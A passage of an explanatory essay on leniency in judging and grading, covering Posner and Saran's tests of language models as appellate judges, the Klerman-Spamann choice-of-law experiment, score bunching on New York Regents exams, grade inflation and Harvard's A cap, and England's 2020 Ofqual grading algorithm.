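GPT-4o could not process all the documents at once, so Posner and Saran had it summarise the trial judgment and the precedent, and gave it the agreed facts and the briefs in full. It upheld 98% of convictions when precedent supported them and 76% when precedent did not. It was slightly harsher on Horvat than on Vuković, but the difference could be due to chance.

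Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a competent formalist that applies precedent correctly. There is reason to be cautious about this, because the model still upheld 38 of 50 convictions (76%) when it was given a precedent for acquittal and the prosecution had conceded the facts. The students upheld about 60% in the same situation, so they responded to precedent more than the model did. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards upholding convictions because appeals courts usually uphold them and its training texts reflect this.

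Twenty-five runs of one model are also very different from 25 judges. The runs vary only because the software picks words partly at random, so they show how consistent one model is. The model was not especially consistent, since 24 of the 100 decisions changed when Posner and Saran repeated every run with the same settings. Those changes are noise in the strict sense because the case was the same.

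The model's written reasons sounded more legalistic than the judges' or the students'. They mentioned precedent 99% of the time and never discussed how the ruling would affect future behaviour, while 63% of the students and 16% of the judges did discuss it. So the students were not applying rules by rote, although they count as formalists by Posner and Saran's measure.

Later models gave less consistent results. Posner and Saran ran 14 further tests with newer models and different randomness settings, and in 12 of them the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured Horvat at both settings tested. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 favoured him at one setting and responded to precedent backwards at the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on Horvat at one setting and neutral at the other, while Gemini 3 Pro was neutral at both.

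Posner and Saran propose that the newer models picked up subtle cues about the defendant because they had the full text, whereas the summaries given to GPT-4o had probably left those cues out. This conflicts with their account of the method. The details about Horvat and Vuković appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. It could also write about Horvat's efforts at reconciliation when asked, so it had the information but didn't act on it.

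### Trying to make a model decide as judges do

Posner and Saran tried six kinds of prompt to bring GPT-4o's decisions closer to the judges'. They first asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so its predictions hardly changed with either the precedent or the defendant.

The researchers then told the model to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. It began to mention Horvat's work for reconciliation in its rulings, but dismissed it as no excuse for what he had done. The model also stopped responding to precedent, which happened to bring its overall rates closer to the judges' but did not make it more lenient toward Horvat. Two rewordings of the instruction, including one that asked the model to consider whether he had expressed regret, made no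 significant difference.

For their next two attempts, Posner and Saran used Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when they asked it to decide the appeal using each judge's philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it argued that the precedent was good policy and applied it, even though it could describe how a realist might depart from the rule.

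In the fifth attempt, Posner and Saran asked the model to act as a legal scholar judging whether the trial court had been correct. It followed precedent more closely than before, and the defendant's character now affected its decisions. They say that this prompt made the model more like a human judge, but by their own description it was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the judges did. Finally, they asked it to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment, and the results were much like those of the original test.

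The researchers' main explanation for these failures is that the model learned the official account of judging from its training texts. Judicial opinions give legal reasons, and textbooks describe judges who follow the law, so these texts seldom show a judge who admits to being moved by sympathy. The researchers also suggest that developers may have trained the model to respect the rule of law. When the researchers asked it to decide a case unethically, it objected at length before agreeing to play an "unethical judge."

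The prompts may partly explain the failure. The model was told to consider sympathy but not how much weight to give it, and a conscientious judge might consider Horvat's regret and conclude that it was irrelevant. Posner and Saran also never showed the model how the judges had voted. They decided against training it further on judges' work, partly because published opinions don't mention sympathy and partly because a lesson from one unusual case might not carry over to others. Their results show only that some fairly simple prompts failed on a 2024 model, so a model might still be able to learn to decide as judges do.

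The judges' decisions were also a doubtful target. To match them, GPT-4o would have had to free Horvat more often when precedent was against him, a pattern that may well be due to chance in which judges took part. A prompt that succeeded might only have made the model copy noise.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) tested 61 federal judges with a more ordinary case. A woman was severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court had set her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

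The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other. The lawsuit took place in a third state, either Wyoming or South Dakota. In Wyoming, the judge had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, a looser test favoured the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time.

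They also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more likeable, through details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer. A judge who sympathised with the driver would prefer Kansas law, because it would spare the driver a large payment, while one who sympathised with the passenger would prefer Nebraska law.

Sympathy made almost no difference. Ten of 30 judges applied the cap when the driver was more likeable, and 9 of 31 when the passenger was. Leniency towards likeable people therefore does not appear consistently in experiments on federal judges, even when the same person designed them and the methods were similar.

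The second experiment doesn't prove the first one wrong. With 61 judges, the true effect of sympathy could plausibly be from about 19 points against the likeable party to 28 points in favour, which overlaps with the range for the war-crimes appeal. The cases also differ. Horvat faced 27 years in prison, while the driver only stood to lose money. Every version of the accident case also described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, which may have influenced the judges more than anyone's occupation did.

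In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5, which could read them all at once, and ran each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state, as Klerman and Spamann define it, in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%). Sympathy had no more effect on GPT-5's choices than on the judges'.

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges. None of the eight models favoured the likeable party. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 had both sometimes favoured Horvat, so findings of sympathy are no more stable in these models than in judges.

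Posner and Saran's breakdown of the votes makes it possible to check which simple guess would have predicted the judges' choices best.

| Guess | Votes predicted correctly, of 61 |
| --- | --- |
| The legally correct state, as the researchers define it | 32 |
| The state whose law helps the more likeable party | 32 |
| The state where the accident happened | 36 |
| Always Nebraska, which has no cap | 42 |

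Predicting that judges would follow the law, or that they would follow their sympathies, would have done little better than chance. The best prediction was that they would avoid the cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, likewise report some bias towards the injured passenger. Posner and Saran call avoiding the cap "cap aversion" and distinguish it from sympathy, since a judge may think that even an unpleasant person deserves full compensation. That view is respectable among American judges; fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and Kansas's did so in 2019, after the experiment.

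### Rules, standards and a flaw in the design

Klerman and Spamann also asked whether a precise rule, like Wyoming's, constrains judges more than an open-ended standard, like South Dakota's. At first sight it does, since ten of the 13 Wyoming judges chose the correct state, compared with 22 of the 48 in South Dakota.

But the two states' laws differ in content as well as precision. Wyoming's points to the place of the accident and South Dakota's, on the researchers' reading, to the friends' home state. A judge who believes that the place of the accident should decide the matter would appear to follow the law in Wyoming and disobey it in South Dakota, regardless of how precise either law is. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge this confound, and Posner and Saran's replication has it too.

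GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's standard 100% of the time and Wyoming's rule 0% of the time. This is more likely because it picked the friends' home state whatever the law was than because it follows standards perfectly and ignores rules. Comparing the two rates can therefore be misleading.

The scoring also treats only one answer under South Dakota's standard as right, though Posner and Saran doubt that there is only one. The relevant factors include where the injury happened and where the parties live, and the materials allow a court to consider which state has the better law. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and all the medical treatment had been there, and thought the friends' shared home in Nebraska was trivial by comparison. That decision is arguable, but it counts as an error in the 52%.

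If either state's law was acceptable in South Dakota, only the 13 Wyoming judges can be marked right or wrong. Three of them departed from the rule, and two of those openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap. GPT-5's record in South Dakota would then show that it is consistent, but not that it is more accurate than the judges.

### Mistakes or judgment

The judges' written reasons suggest that many of the South Dakota decisions were simply mistakes. Of the 26 judges there who chose the "wrong" state, 14 argued that the two friends did not share a home state. They did share one at the time of the accident, which is the time that counts, but the driver later moved away. GPT-4o made the same mistake in most of its wrong rulings, and GPT-5 avoided it.

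Confusion about where people lived can't be the whole explanation, because it should have caused errors about equally often in both directions. When the correct answer was Kansas, with its cap, 17 of 23 South Dakota judges chose Nebraska, but only 9 of 25 chose Kansas when the correct answer was Nebraska. Judges were about twice as likely to get the law wrong when the mistake gave the passenger full compensation. Perhaps some of them looked less hard for flaws in an argument when they wanted its conclusion to be right.

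None of those 17 judges mentioned the cap. A third of GPT-4o's comparable rulings did, and some cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing its law. Someone reading the opinions could therefore have spotted the model's preference for full compensation but not the judges'.

Formalists will see all this as a case for the machine. John Roberts told the Senate in 2005, before he became Chief Justice, that judges are like umpires: "Umpires don't make the rules; they apply them." On that view, GPT-5 did the job and the judges didn't. (Umpires, as the calls at 0-2 show, do rather more than apply the rules.)

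Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view, arguing that judges who bend a rule to avoid an unjust result keep the law workable and maintain public confidence in it, and that models may be unable to do this. They apply the same argument to the bail research described earlier, in which an algorithm outperformed judges. New York's statute required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but many also considered public safety. That was a failure by the statute's standard, but Posner and Saran think it may have been a normal and useful part of how law adapts.

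Their main evidence that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals is that it decided like a student, and they say nobody thinks students make better judges. That conclusion doesn't follow, because students may be better at following precedent, since their teachers grade them on applying the law. Experience could make a judge more casual about precedent even as it improves her handling of witnesses and evidence. The argument also doesn't apply to the accident case, which no students decided.

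The two experiments should be judged differently. Whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction can't depend on who the defendant is, because the answer will govern the next defendant too. A judge who frees Horvat but not Vuković on that question makes the law depend on charm or nationality, and few realists would defend that. Refusing to apply a cap is easier to defend as a judgment about fairness, because a judge can apply the same reasoning to every injured person, likeable or not. It somewhat resembles equity, which corrects a general rule that works badly in a particular case.

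A court that wants to give Horvat credit for his regret can better do so at sentencing, when judges may often take remorse into account. Posner and Saran did not ask a model to choose a sentence in either experiment. GPT-4o was right to ignore Horvat's regret on a point of law, but ignoring remorse could be a fault in sentencing, because a model that never gave it weight would be harsher than the law is meant to be.

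### Formal law or law as practised

Posner and Saran ask whether developers should train models on formal law or on the "law in action," the realists' term for law as judges practise it. Their results suggest that developers are already getting models that follow formal law, without having chosen this. In the accident case, the two models that followed the law every time were among the newest, and the ones that avoided the cap were older or weaker.

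Training a model on law as practised would be difficult. Published opinions contain the official reasons, so a model trained to imitate them would learn to write like a formalist. A model trained on the votes would have the same problem as one trained on umpires' calls, because the votes don't show whether a judge departed from the law out of a sense of justice or by mistake, such as forgetting when the driver moved house. Even the researchers who designed the war-crimes appeal, and know exactly what each judge read, can't tell this from the 31 votes.

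A model that copied judges faithfully would also have to decide partly on fairness or sympathy and then write an opinion that explains the decision by precedent. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge. Human judges may already work this way, but a losing party can appeal to other judges, and voters have some say in who gets appointed. For now, Posner and Saran would limit machines to low-stakes disputes in which people agree that a rule should apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results.

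## Teachers who round up, and grades that rise over time

Unlike judges, who rarely know the people whose cases they decide, teachers often mark the work of pupils they have taught all year. A teacher who finds an extra point for a pupil on 64 when the pass mark is 65 is showing situational leniency, because closeness to the pass mark is not one of the marking criteria.

Grade inflation is a rise in grades over time without a matching rise in what students know or can do. It resembles the general leniency of a judge who gives everyone light sentences.

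### A bulge at the pass mark

High school pupils in New York State take the Regents examinations, which are scored from 0 to 100. In the 2000s they needed at least 65 in five core subjects for a standard diploma, and some older pupils could get a lesser diploma with 55. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers. Andrews (2016) reports that pupils were 14 times as likely to score 65 as 64 in history, and five times as likely in English.

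Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, used this bulge to estimate how many scores teachers had raised. Their method, known as bunching, starts by counting the pupils at each score. The researchers then fit a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the scores around the cutoffs. The curve estimates how many pupils would have had those scores if markers had paid no attention to the pass mark. If teachers lifted pupils over it, some will be missing below the cutoff and about the same number will be extra above it. Averaging the two gives the estimate:

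pupils moved = ½ × (missing below the cutoff + extra at or just above it)

For example, suppose the curve predicts 100 pupils at each score from 60 to 65, but 60 pupils have each score from 60 to 64, and 300 have 65. The 200 pupils missing below the cutoff match the 200 extra at 65, so teachers raised the scores of 200 of the 500 pupils who should have just failed, or 40%. From 2004 to 2010, teachers in New York City actually raised more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just short, about 6% of all core exams. The method can't identify which pupils they helped, and it doesn't detect leniency spread evenly over the whole scale.

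Honest corrections could explain some of the changes, but not the overall pattern. State rules required schools to re-mark maths and science papers that scored from 60 to 64. Honest re-marking would have lowered some scores too, but Dee and colleagues found no cluster of extra scores below that range. In maths and science, nearly all the extra scores were at exactly 55 or 65. Teachers corrected scores only when pupils had been unlucky, and they stopped as soon as the pupil passed. A smaller bulge appeared even in a 2001 chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions, which leave little room to give a pupil the benefit of the doubt.

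### Why the teachers did it

Teachers raised near misses even when their schools had less reason to want more passes. They raised 60% in 2001 and 2002, before the federal government and the city began rating schools partly on these exams, and 42% from 2008 to 2010, when both rating systems were running. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses for better results, teachers at those schools raised slightly fewer near misses (41%) than teachers at the comparison schools (44%). Teachers also raised 37% of near misses on optional exams such as physics, which were not required for graduation.

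The practice depended on who was marking. Where a school kept the same teachers in a subject, its rate of rounding up tended to persist. Where they had all left, the school's earlier rate predicted almost nothing about its later one. Dee and colleagues conclude, mostly by ruling out other motives, that teachers probably wanted to spare pupils the consequences of barely failing. They also describe the practice as a "cultural norm", so some teachers may have done what their colleagues did.

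Teachers were less likely to raise near-miss scores for pupils who had disciplinary records or many absences, or who were Black or Hispanic. The gap for badly behaved pupils arose within schools, which suggests that teachers were using what they knew about individual pupils. Some of the racial gap came from differences between schools.

The leniency ended quickly. In February 2011, *The Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the scores, and in May the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring papers that fell just short. Teachers raised between 62% and 73% of near misses at the 65 cutoff in June 2010, and between 13% and 17% a year later. Some schools then sent their papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. In June 2012, the rate fell below 1% at those schools and was 12% elsewhere. By 2013 every high school in the city used central marking, and the bulge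 was gone.

Most of the leniency had therefore depended on teachers looking at the exam paper a second time. A teacher marking an essay for the first time may not know that the total will come to 64. Under central marking, the markers also no longer knew the pupils, but they might have been careful anyway because they were working after a newspaper scandal.

### Who gained and who lost

Because rounding up ended suddenly, Dee and colleagues could measure its effects by comparing pupils who scored near the cutoff with pupils who scored well above it, before and after the change. They estimate that having a score raised made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to complete the courses for an advanced diploma. Their figures imply roughly the following outcomes for 100 pupils who would once have been rounded up but now failed.

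| Outcome after failing | Pupils |
| --- | --- |
| Retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma | 50 |
| Never passed, and would not have graduated anyway | 23 |
| Never passed, and missed a diploma they would otherwise have got | 17 |
| Retook the exam, passed and went on to advanced courses | 10 |

For half the pupils, rounding up spared them only some study and another exam. The last figure is the least certain, as its margin of error just includes zero. A teacher holding a paper marked 63 can't tell which of these groups the pupil belongs to. She has to weigh the risk that he will drop out if she doesn't round up against the smaller risk that he will miss the push he needed if she does.

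Rounding up produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year in New York City. It also narrowed the gap in graduation rates between Black and white pupils by about half a percentage point. Teachers raised a smaller share of Black pupils' near misses, but the gap still narrowed because more Black pupils had scores close to the cutoff.

### Pupils who had a bad day

Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson found similar bulges in Sweden's national maths tests, which pupils take in their last year before upper secondary school. They reported in 2016 that teachers tended to help pupils who had done worse than usual on the day, and did not discriminate by sex or immigrant background. Diamond and Persson compared pupils within the range where teachers could change the grade with pupils just outside it. According to Dee and colleagues, this comparison showed that a raised score led to an extra half-year to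 a year of education. The gains were larger for weaker pupils, who may also have earned more later. Raising a score did not improve a pupil's maths, so the benefits must have come from the opportunities or encouragement that a better grade brought.

Raising the score of a pupil who had a bad day may make it more accurate. A test score is a noisy measure of what a pupil knows, and so is a year of classwork. If a teacher trusts the two equally, her best estimate is their average. With a pass mark of 65, a pupil who scores 62 but usually works at 72 averages 67 and should pass, while one who scores 62 and usually works at 60 averages 61 and should fail. An umpire reasons similarly when he combines what he saw with what he expects at that count.

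But a teacher who wanted only to be accurate would also mark some pupils down. A pupil who usually scores 58 but gets 66 on a lucky day would be given about 62, which is below the pass mark, yet a teacher is unlikely to take away his pass. Rounding only upwards makes sense if wrongly failing a pupil is worse than wrongly passing one, because failing a pupil should then require stronger evidence. The New York teachers don't seem to have been thinking mainly about bad days, since among near misses they were slightly less likely to help pupils with strong earlier test scores.

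### Telling inflation from better learning

Grades can also rise because pupils are learning more. The usual check is to compare grades with a measure that teachers don't control. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) did this for high school pupils in Los Angeles. From 2004 to 2013, the average grade rose from 2.25 to 2.45 on a scale where an A is worth four points. Grades also rose among pupils with similar scores on a state test, by 0.23 for those who scored close to the average and by 0.34 for those with extremely high scores.

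This comparison assumes that the same position on the test represented the same knowledge in both years. Tests also don't measure some of what teachers grade, such as effort, which might have improved. But the pattern is widespread in American high schools, where grades have risen by nearly half a letter grade in 40 years and test scores have not risen to match.

Universities seldom have a common test to compare with their grades. At Harvard, A's made up 24% of grades in 2005 and 60.2% in 2025, according to The Harvard Independent. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share in the university's philosophy courses rose from 30% to 66% in ten years. Harvard's students may have improved, but it is unlikely that twice as many now do outstanding work in philosophy as did a decade ago. The student handbook reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction". By that standard the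 grades are biased even if students have improved, because most of a class can't be extraordinary.

### Why grades keep rising

A teacher can have good reasons to give higher grades without believing the work is better. Students may rate a generous grader more highly, which matters to a lecturer whose promotion depends partly on those ratings. They may also avoid a strict grader's course, and a department with empty courses may lose money or posts. Schools face similar pressure where parents choose between them and funding follows the pupil. A school that grades generously can win university places for its pupils at the expense of better pupils from stricter schools.

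*Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report to the faculty by Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, examined rising grades. According to Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, the report attributed the rise partly to professors' fear of seeming harsher than their colleagues and of losing students. Administrators had also encouraged professors to consider hardship and "imposter syndrome" (the feeling of not deserving one's place) when evaluating students. Sympathy for individual students can therefore contribute to a general rise in grades, particularly when an institution recommends it to all professors.

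The Harvard economist David Laibson, quoted in The Williams Record, calls grading "a collective action problem". When some instructors raise their grades, others come under pressure to follow. An instructor who holds out leaves her students with lower averages, and employers can't tell that her B represents the same work as a colleague's A. Even if she believes stricter grades would be better for everyone, she can be right not to go first.

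### Lenient teachers and later earnings

Generous grades might encourage students to keep trying, or they might remove a reason to study. To find out which, Denning and colleagues studied high school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland. They predicted each student's grades from test scores, earlier grades, attendance and other records. They counted a teacher as generally lenient if her students' grades were higher than predicted, and as lenient at the pass mark if more of her students passed than predicted. They then estimated the effect of each kind of leniency, holding constant the other kind and the teacher's ability to raise test scores.

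The table gives the effects of one year with maths and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient than average. The college and earnings results come from Maryland.

| Outcome | General leniency | Leniency at the pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next year's maths score, Los Angeles | 0.024 standard deviations lower | No effect |
| Graduating within five years, Los Angeles | 0.8 points less likely | 0.5 points more likely |
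| Graduating within five years, Maryland | 0.1 points less likely | 0.2 points more likely |
| Enrolling in a two-year college course | Less likely | More likely |
| Completing a four-year degree | No effect | Less likely |
| Early earnings | $56 to $145 a year lower | Slightly higher for three years |

Leniency at the pass mark also made pupils less likely to repeat a year, and helped weaker pupils most. These results broadly match those from New York. Passing pupils who would otherwise have failed keeps some of them in school, but may lead others to aim lower. General leniency reduced later test scores among both stronger and weaker pupils.

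Denning and colleagues calculate that a generally lenient teacher costs each year's pupils a total of $213,872 in lifetime earnings, or roughly $2,300 for each of about 92 pupils. The calculation assumes that an earnings loss of about 0.9%, measured over the first six years after high school, lasts for a whole career. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

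Pupils with one lenient teacher earned less, even though employers and colleges saw a better grade and didn't know that it came easily. This suggests that the pupils had learned less, and that this outweighed the benefit of the grade. If every teacher became more lenient, pupils would also lose the advantage of having a better grade than others.

Seth Gershenson and co-authors had already reported that pupils of strict graders do better on later tests. But they judged a teacher's strictness by comparing her pupils' grades with their test scores in the same year, without accounting for earlier scores. A teacher whose pupils were already strong could therefore look strict. When Denning and colleagues built their own version of this measure, they found substantial bias of this kind. Their improved measure still links stricter grading to better scores on later tests.

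Two other studies they cite support the finding. The US Naval Academy assigns students to instructors at random, and those with generous graders did worse in follow-on courses. When North Carolina adopted a more lenient grading scale, attendance and college-entrance test scores fell for some students. The North Carolina study is closer to grade inflation because the whole state changed at once, whereas the others compare teachers under the same system.

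### Ten students and seven favours

Lenient grades can also do harm because there are many of them. Suppose ten students take a course, and three do A work while seven do B work. A firm interviews only students with A's and has time to see four. One of the seven, Nadia, had flu on the day of the exam, so the teacher gives her an A. The firm sees Nadia as well as the three who did A work. Nobody loses an interview, and the firm can decide whether she is good enough.

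The other six have their reasons too. One works nights, and another has been looking after his father. Raising any one of their grades instead of Nadia's would have been just as harmless. The teacher raises all of them, so the firm has to choose by lot among students with A's.

| B students raised to an A | Total A's | Chance of an interview with an A | Average number of the three A-level students interviewed |
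| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 57% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 10 | 40% | 1.2 |

After seven favours, the firm can't tell from the grades who did the best work. The three who did A work have lost the most, but Nadia's chance of an interview has also dropped from 100% to 40%. If everyone is already getting an A next year, the teacher won't be able to help a student with flu. The firm may stop looking at grades and rely on personal recommendations, which probably won't help the student who works nights.

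Leniency is self-defeating in this way when it affects something scarce. Diplomas aren't scarce in that sense, because giving one pupil a diploma doesn't take one from another. This may be why rounding up at the pass mark is easier to defend than generosity with top grades. Still, a diploma might be worth less to everyone if employers learned that schools gave it too easily. Dee and colleagues could not measure this effect.

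Rounding up and grade inflation also differ morally because of the teacher's reasons. Nadia's flu is a reason specific to her, and the teacher could explain it to the rest of the class. The teacher could hardly tell them that she gave higher grades because her student ratings were falling or because the lecturer next door had done so. Those reasons concern her own position and would apply equally to a student who had done no work.

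This defence is much weaker when rounding up becomes a habit. A New York teacher who raised every 63 to 65 had lowered the pass mark for her own school rather than responded to a particular pupil. A pupil with the same score at a stricter school had to take the exam again.

### Harvard limits its A's

In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted by 458 to 201 to limit A's in undergraduate courses from the autumn of 2027, as Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports. An instructor may give A's to 20% of the class plus four more students. In a class of n students, the largest permitted share is:

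20% + 4/n

The limit allows six A's in a seminar of ten, 34 in a lecture course of 150, and one for every student in a class of five. Supporters expect A's to fall from about two-thirds of letter grades to about one-third. The university will also award honours based on students' average rank within their courses instead of their grade averages.

The cap addresses the collective action problem because no instructor has to be strict alone. The report had some effect even before there was a cap. According to Fox News, the share of A's fell by nearly seven percentage points after it came out. But by Rinard's figures, the share in philosophy rose from 62% to 66% that academic year.

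The Harvard Crimson editorial board's *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) argues that limiting the number of A's confuses a common grading standard with a common distribution of grades. In a very advanced mathematics course, nearly every student may do work that would earn an A elsewhere. The objection is sound, because the cap will sometimes deny an A to a student who would have earned it among weaker classmates. Instructors can avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, but then their best students get no distinction. Rinard, who voted for the cap, concedes that it may not be the best solution but thinks the faculty "had to try something."

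A cap on A's may not last. Princeton restricted A's in the 2000s and later dropped the policy after complaints about stress and competition, according to Newser's *Harvard Mulling 20% Cap on 'A' Grades*. Yale was considering a cap in November 2026, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026).

Under a cap, an instructor who has already given out all her A's can raise a student who had flu to an A only by taking one away from someone else. She would have to decide whether his illness justified that, which she never had to do when A's were unlimited. But Harvard put no limit on A-minuses, so she can still give him one, and the old pressure on instructors may move down to that grade.

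## Grading by machine: England in 2020 and language-model graders

Harvard's cap limits the number of A's in a class before anyone has read the students' work. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, went further and used a statistical model to work out how many of each grade a school should get in each subject. Because of the pandemic, the government had cancelled that summer's exams, including A levels, which pupils take at 18 and universities use to decide whom to admit. A level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail.

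Ofqual asked teachers to predict the grade each pupil would most likely have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. The predicted grades were generous. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calculates that they would have raised the share of A*s at A level from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%.

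Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. Suppose ten pupils would get an A on seven days out of ten, and ten others would get one on three days out of ten. An exam would produce about ten A's, and a teacher who predicted each pupil's most likely grade would also predict ten. A teacher who predicted each pupil's grade on a good day would predict 20.

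Some schools' predictions were more optimistic than others', so accepting them would have favoured pupils with the most generous teachers. Ofqual decided to replace most of the predicted grades but keep the teachers' rankings, because people compare pupils more reliably than they predict grades.

### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

The model started from the school's recent results in the subject. In Ofqual's worked example, 17 of a school's 89 past pupils (19.1%) had got an A or A*.

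It then adjusted for whether this year's pupils were stronger than their predecessors. Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten bands by their average results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, and calculated how often each band had gone on to get each A level grade. In its sample table, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 6.7% of the fifth band. At those national rates, 18.8% of the school's past pupils and 22.5% of its 31 current ones would get an A or better. The current group was therefore stronger by 3.7 percentage points, and the model added most of that difference to the school's record:

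predicted share = past share + r × (expected share for current pupils − expected share for past pupils)

Here r is the proportion of pupils with GCSE records in the past or the current group, whichever is lower. It stops the adjustment from depending too much on a few pupils. The school had records for 85 of its 89 past pupils. If it had them for all its current pupils, the prediction was 22.6%, or seven pupils out of 31. The seven pupils the teachers had ranked highest would get an A or A*. In a large class, the teachers' predicted grades made no difference.

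### An able pupil at a weak school

Leah is in a physics class of 20. Of the 60 pupils who took physics at her school in the last three years, none got an A* and three got an A. Her class is much like earlier ones, except that it has Leah, whose GCSE results put her in the top band, in place of a pupil from the fifth band. Her teacher predicts an A* and ranks her first. The calculation below uses Ofqual's sample table and assumes complete records.

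| | A* | A or better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of past pupils | 0% | 5% |
| Adjustment for Leah's GCSE results | +1.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Predicted share of this year's class | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| Predicted number of pupils | 0.36 | 1.72 |

Rounding to the nearest whole pupil gives the class two A's and no A*, so Leah gets an A. She would have got an A even with ordinary GCSE results, because she is ranked first and the school's record alone was enough for one A. Her results bring the class a second A, which goes to Tom, the second-ranked pupil. If a quarter of the school's past pupils had got A*s, Leah would have got one too.

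An A is a plausible grade for Leah, since only 36% of top-band pupils in the sample table got an A*. But her teacher, who has seen her work, could only rank her first, and had no way to record in the model that she was better than anyone the school had taught before.

### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

A school's record is a poor guide to the results of a few pupils. If every pupil at a school has a 20% chance of an A, a year group of 100 will nearly always get between 12 and 28 As. A class of five will get none about a third of the time and two or more about a quarter of the time, so a model that always predicted exactly one would usually be wrong.

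Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, based on both current and past entries. For the smallest groups it used the teachers' grades alone. Since those grades were generous, pupils in small classes kept the benefit of the doubt that pupils in large classes lost under the model. This sharply raised results in some A level subjects and helped schools that teach in small groups, as many private schools do. The attempt to remove one kind of leniency had introduced another, which depended on class size rather than the quality of a pupil's work.

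### The reversal

Pupils received their A level results on 13 August. The model had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by one or more grades, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Both figures can be right, but a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade.

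Pupils protested in London, and on 17 August the authorities gave up the model's results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Like the New York teachers who rounded up near misses, the authorities corrected mistakes only in the pupil's favour.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used their own models and also went back to teachers' grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the official statistics watchdog, then reviewed all four nations' models at the request of the Royal Statistical Society. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) concludes that the exam regulators acted with integrity but placed a great deal of confidence in a model's ability to predict one grade for each pupil in each subject. They checked the results mainly in aggregate, with little human review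 of individual grades, and expected appeals to deal with any problems. The report also concludes that the concern about pupils whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions was foreseeable. The education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms" for the following year's grades.

### Strictness, or other people's results

The protests do not seem to have been simply an objection to strict grading, although the public accepted far more generous results in place of the withdrawn grades. The withdrawn grades were not strict by the standards of earlier years, and the share of A level grades at A or above had risen by 2.4 percentage points since 2019. In normal years, exam boards also use statistics to help set grade boundaries, and many pupils do worse than their teachers expected, without national protests.

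The Office for Statistics Regulation identifies a different main cause, the perception that the system disadvantaged poorer pupils. The regulators' own analyses had found that gaps between social groups did not widen. That finding doesn't answer Leah's complaint, because a model can leave the average gap between two groups unchanged while lowering the grades of the best pupils at weak schools and raising those of the worst pupils at strong ones. She is like the honest passenger with a dead phone on a football night, who is treated worse because of what other passengers usually do.

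Pupils who lost a grade could object both to the lower grade and to the reason for it, so the protests can't show which mattered more. Ofqual could have ignored schools' records and been equally strict by lowering every school's predictions by the same amount, but that would have punished pupils whose teachers had predicted honestly. To find out which teachers had been generous, Ofqual had to compare their predictions with something, and without exams it had little except earlier pupils' results.

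Being judged by others' results seems to have mattered more, since people put up with disappointing grades in ordinary years, when pupils have sat the exam. But pupils in 2020 could compare their grades with a teacher's assessment that the government had asked for, which probably made the loss feel worse.

### Language models as markers

A language-model grader is a language model used to score work by people or other models. It reads the work itself, so it doesn't need a school's past results. Some people may also hope it will lack the sympathy that leads teachers to round up.

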